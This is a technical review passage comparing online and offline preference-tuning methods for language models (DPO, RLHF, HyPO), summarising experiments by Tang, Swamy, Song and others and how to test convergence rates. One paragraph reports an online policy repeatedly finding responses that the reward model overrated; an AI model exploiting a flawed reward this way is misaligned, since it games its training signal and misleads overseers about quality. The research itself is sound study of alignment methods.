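*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline learners given the same preference data. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline learner trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online learner fitted a proxy preference model of the same size to the labels, then used it to rank new pairs of responses from the current policy. Both used the loss function of identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO.

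At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often according to the gold model. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets, although the difference was smaller for harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline results included the best of several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online method used one fixed setting.

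Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on the online learner's own data in random order | Little improvement, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The offline responses are poor | Train offline on gold-labelled pairs from the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Preference models classify pairs better than policies do | Compare each policy's classification accuracy with its win rate | Preference models were more accurate, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
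| The loss function is at fault | Train only on the preferred response in each pair | The difference remained, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The difference narrowed slowly |

The first result does not match the theory for linear rewards, where fitting a policy to comparisons is a convex problem and the order of the data does not affect the solution. If shuffling the data lowers the win rate, the difference must come from how a neural network learns in a limited number of steps. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the tolerance for slightly outdated responses.

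Coverage alone fails to explain the difference between online training and training on the shuffled data for small models with a contrastive loss, but it may explain more of it in other cases. When the learner trained only on preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also made much better use of the shuffled data on two of the three tasks tested.

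The second result does not contradict the theorem that data covering π* are enough, because that theorem is about a pessimistic algorithm and the offline learner used no pessimism. Data from a strong policy contain few bad responses, so they do little to stop an offline learner from raising the probability of bad responses outside the data. Two responses from the same strong policy may also be so similar that comparing them provides little information. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or a policy close to it.

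The bounds assume a policy oracle, meaning that training produces the exact Gibbs policy. An optimal policy should be able to rank its own responses by comparing their probabilities with those under the reference model, but none of the trained policies did this significantly better than chance. Tang and colleagues infer that all of them were probably far from optimal, so the experiments include a large source of error that the bounds leave out.

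### Why a detour through a reward model might help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model achieves nothing. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and both optimizations are exact, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy, however many comparisons there are and whatever they cover. Linear rewards with known features satisfy the first condition when DPO searches only the Gibbs policies of those rewards. (The earlier examples in which DPO fails and RLHF succeeds involve policies that no bounded reward could produce.)

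In experiments on Reddit summaries, online training nevertheless clearly outperformed offline training. Both methods used the same labels, the same starting model and the DPO loss. For the online version, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 responses per prompt and paired the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. They found that extra training steps did not explain the advantage, and that nearly tripling the online data with new prompts barely improved the win rate.

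Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, the reward is a simpler function than the best policy, and a network can learn it from fewer comparisons. Two further experiments support this. Online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point for two-word summaries, which are almost as easy to write as to judge. It brought no improvement when the reward measured overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by that reward requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it, so writing is no harder than judging.

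Bounds for linear rewards cannot capture this effect, because a linear reward and its Gibbs policy have the same d weights and are equally hard to learn. So the advantage of online training in these experiments is not evidence for the theorems about exploration or coverage.

Song and colleagues tested a prediction closer to their own theory, that offline DPO controls the KL divergence poorly where it has no data. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), keeps the DPO loss on offline comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. Training requires no reward model and no new labels. The table shows the results on Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs.

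| Policy size | Method | Win rate (GPT-4) | Reward-model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher reward and a lower divergence, so its regularized objective, computed with the reward model's scores, was higher for every β. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its divergence also grew less over five passes through the data. These results agree with the theory about missing coverage, and the added penalty is the main difference between the methods. However, the results do not show that KL control accounts for the whole advantage of online training, because HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO.

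On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, HyPO only matched the starting model, and DPO scored below it.

### Results that point the other way

Online training can do worse than offline training when the reward model is unreliable. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, used the same external reward model for offline and online DPO. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 points from the baseline. The paper attributes this to the online policy repeatedly finding responses that the reward model overrated. The online theorems exclude this problem by assuming that new labels reflect the true reward.

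*AIR* (2025) compared sources of response pairs for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Pairs with one response from this model and one from an external model gave the best average benchmark score, 1.38 points above pairs of external responses and 2.56 above pairs of the model's own responses. The model's own responses all came from the starting model, so in the theory's terms this was an offline experiment that compared data-collecting policies, and it is not evidence against online data. The external models may have covered good responses that the starting model rarely wrote.

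The studies' results also conflict on which tasks benefit. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the training algorithm fixed and found that a policy's own responses help mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 percentage points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests. The two scales are not comparable, but a 30-point difference is not small. The bounds cannot resolve this conflict, because they depend on coverage and reward error, and a task's subject determines neither.

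Fixed data may also be less of a limitation than the comparisons suggest. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) modified several loss functions to imitate how people misperceive probabilities. Models trained on offline data with the modified losses could match those trained online, and training ran up to six times faster. This suggests that the choice of loss function accounts for some of the measured difference between offline and online training. The result is consistent with the lower bounds for fixed datasets, which concern the worst case.

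The evidence on deliberate exploration is mixed too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) held the prompts, starting policy and labelling budget fixed in online DPO, varied only the judge and the rule for choosing pairs, and found that choosing pairs at random was a strong baseline. But Han and Goyal (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, report that they consistently needed fewer labels when they generated many responses and chose which pairs to label by a criterion derived from their theory. Their theory gives upper and lower bounds on the gap of a DPO policy. Both bounds use the same information matrix, which depends on the chosen pairs much as Σ_D does.

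### What the experiments hold fixed

A controlled test would give both learners the same number of labels, the same true reward and the same β. The next table compares the main studies on these points.

| Study | Labels | Regularization | Reward used for new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 3B model | equal, 77,000 each | β = 0.1 for all methods | gold reward |
| Kim and colleagues, summaries | five times as many online | β = 0.1 for both | gold reward |
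| Lanchantin and colleagues | updated generator supplies new pairs | reference model moves in some runs | answer checker or reward model |
| Tang and colleagues | same original labels | offline strength tuned, online strength fixed | proxy fitted to those labels |
| Swamy and colleagues | same original labels | same settings for both | proxy fitted to those labels |
| Song and colleagues | same original labels | extra KL penalty in HyPO | none |

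Only the first study closely matches the conditions of the first prediction. None of the six uses a reward linear in frozen features or measures a coverage coefficient such as D². The second prediction therefore has only indirect support, from the finding that old responses become less useful as the policy moves away from them.

When an experimenter always marks the higher-scoring response as the winner, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for user requests, the labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Narrow and large wins look the same, so the comparisons no longer reveal the scale of the reward, and β does not have the same meaning as in the theorems.

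### The 1/n rate remains untested

None of these language-model studies measures how the regularized gap shrinks with n at a fixed β. Among those that vary the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues, for instance, measured the peak true reward, which is closer to retuning β for each dataset.

Two older results concern only the reward model, so they don't determine how fast a policy improves with more data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that accuracy on held-out comparisons rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that larger datasets did not always improve accuracy on a broader benchmark. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from one dataset were better than 140,000 from another.

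Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset, and online DPO's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points above offline DPO's. Win rate does not include the KL penalty, and we cannot infer from a constant difference between two methods how fast either approaches the optimum.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking savings in labels. Its online method updates the reward model and policy as labels arrive and uses uncertainty estimates to choose informative comparisons. With Gemma models, the method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The paper extrapolates that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones.

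Taken at face value, these figures mean that a 50-fold increase in online labels has the same effect as a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels. If both methods followed power laws, the number of offline labels needed would grow roughly as the square of the number of online labels, as it would if the offline method had a 1/√n rate and the online method a 1/n rate. But this comparison uses only one measured pair and one extrapolated pair, and the online method differs from the baseline in several ways. The theory also allows a fixed dataset to reach the 1/n rate when its coverage is good enough, so it does not predict this relation in general.

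The closest experiment with equal budgets and several sample sizes comes from protein modelling. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on one protein, with 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations of proposed structures for each method. The two performed about equally with 100 evaluations. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Online DPO's growing advantage is in the direction the theory predicts. Offline DPO's flat scores match neither the slow nor the fast rate, which suggests that something other than the number of evaluations limited the method.

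Experimenters could use a gold reward to test the rate on a language model. They would sample labels from the Bradley–Terry model, hold β and the data-collection method fixed, and estimate the objective, expected gold reward minus β times the KL divergence, for several values of n. They would not need to know the optimum, because it is the same for every n. With each tenfold increase in data, the improvement in the objective should shrink to one tenth of the previous improvement under the 1/n law, or to about a third under the 1/√n law. If the gold reward were linear in frozen features, an approximation-error floor would not hide the difference between the two laws.

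Noise would be a serious obstacle to testing the fast rate. In the summarization runs of Song and colleagues, the KL divergence varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4.2. At β = 0.1, this variation alone changes the regularized objective by 0.13 to 0.42, whereas the fast rate applies only to suboptimality gaps below about 0.1.

The policies would also have to be close enough to the optimum. In Xiong and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter experiment, hybrid GSHF's gold reward was 0.52 higher than offline DPO's. If the gold scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, offline DPO's regularized gap was larger than β unless the hybrid policy's KL divergence exceeded offline DPO's by at least 4. A gap that large would put offline DPO on the slow side of the crossover even with all 77,000 labels.
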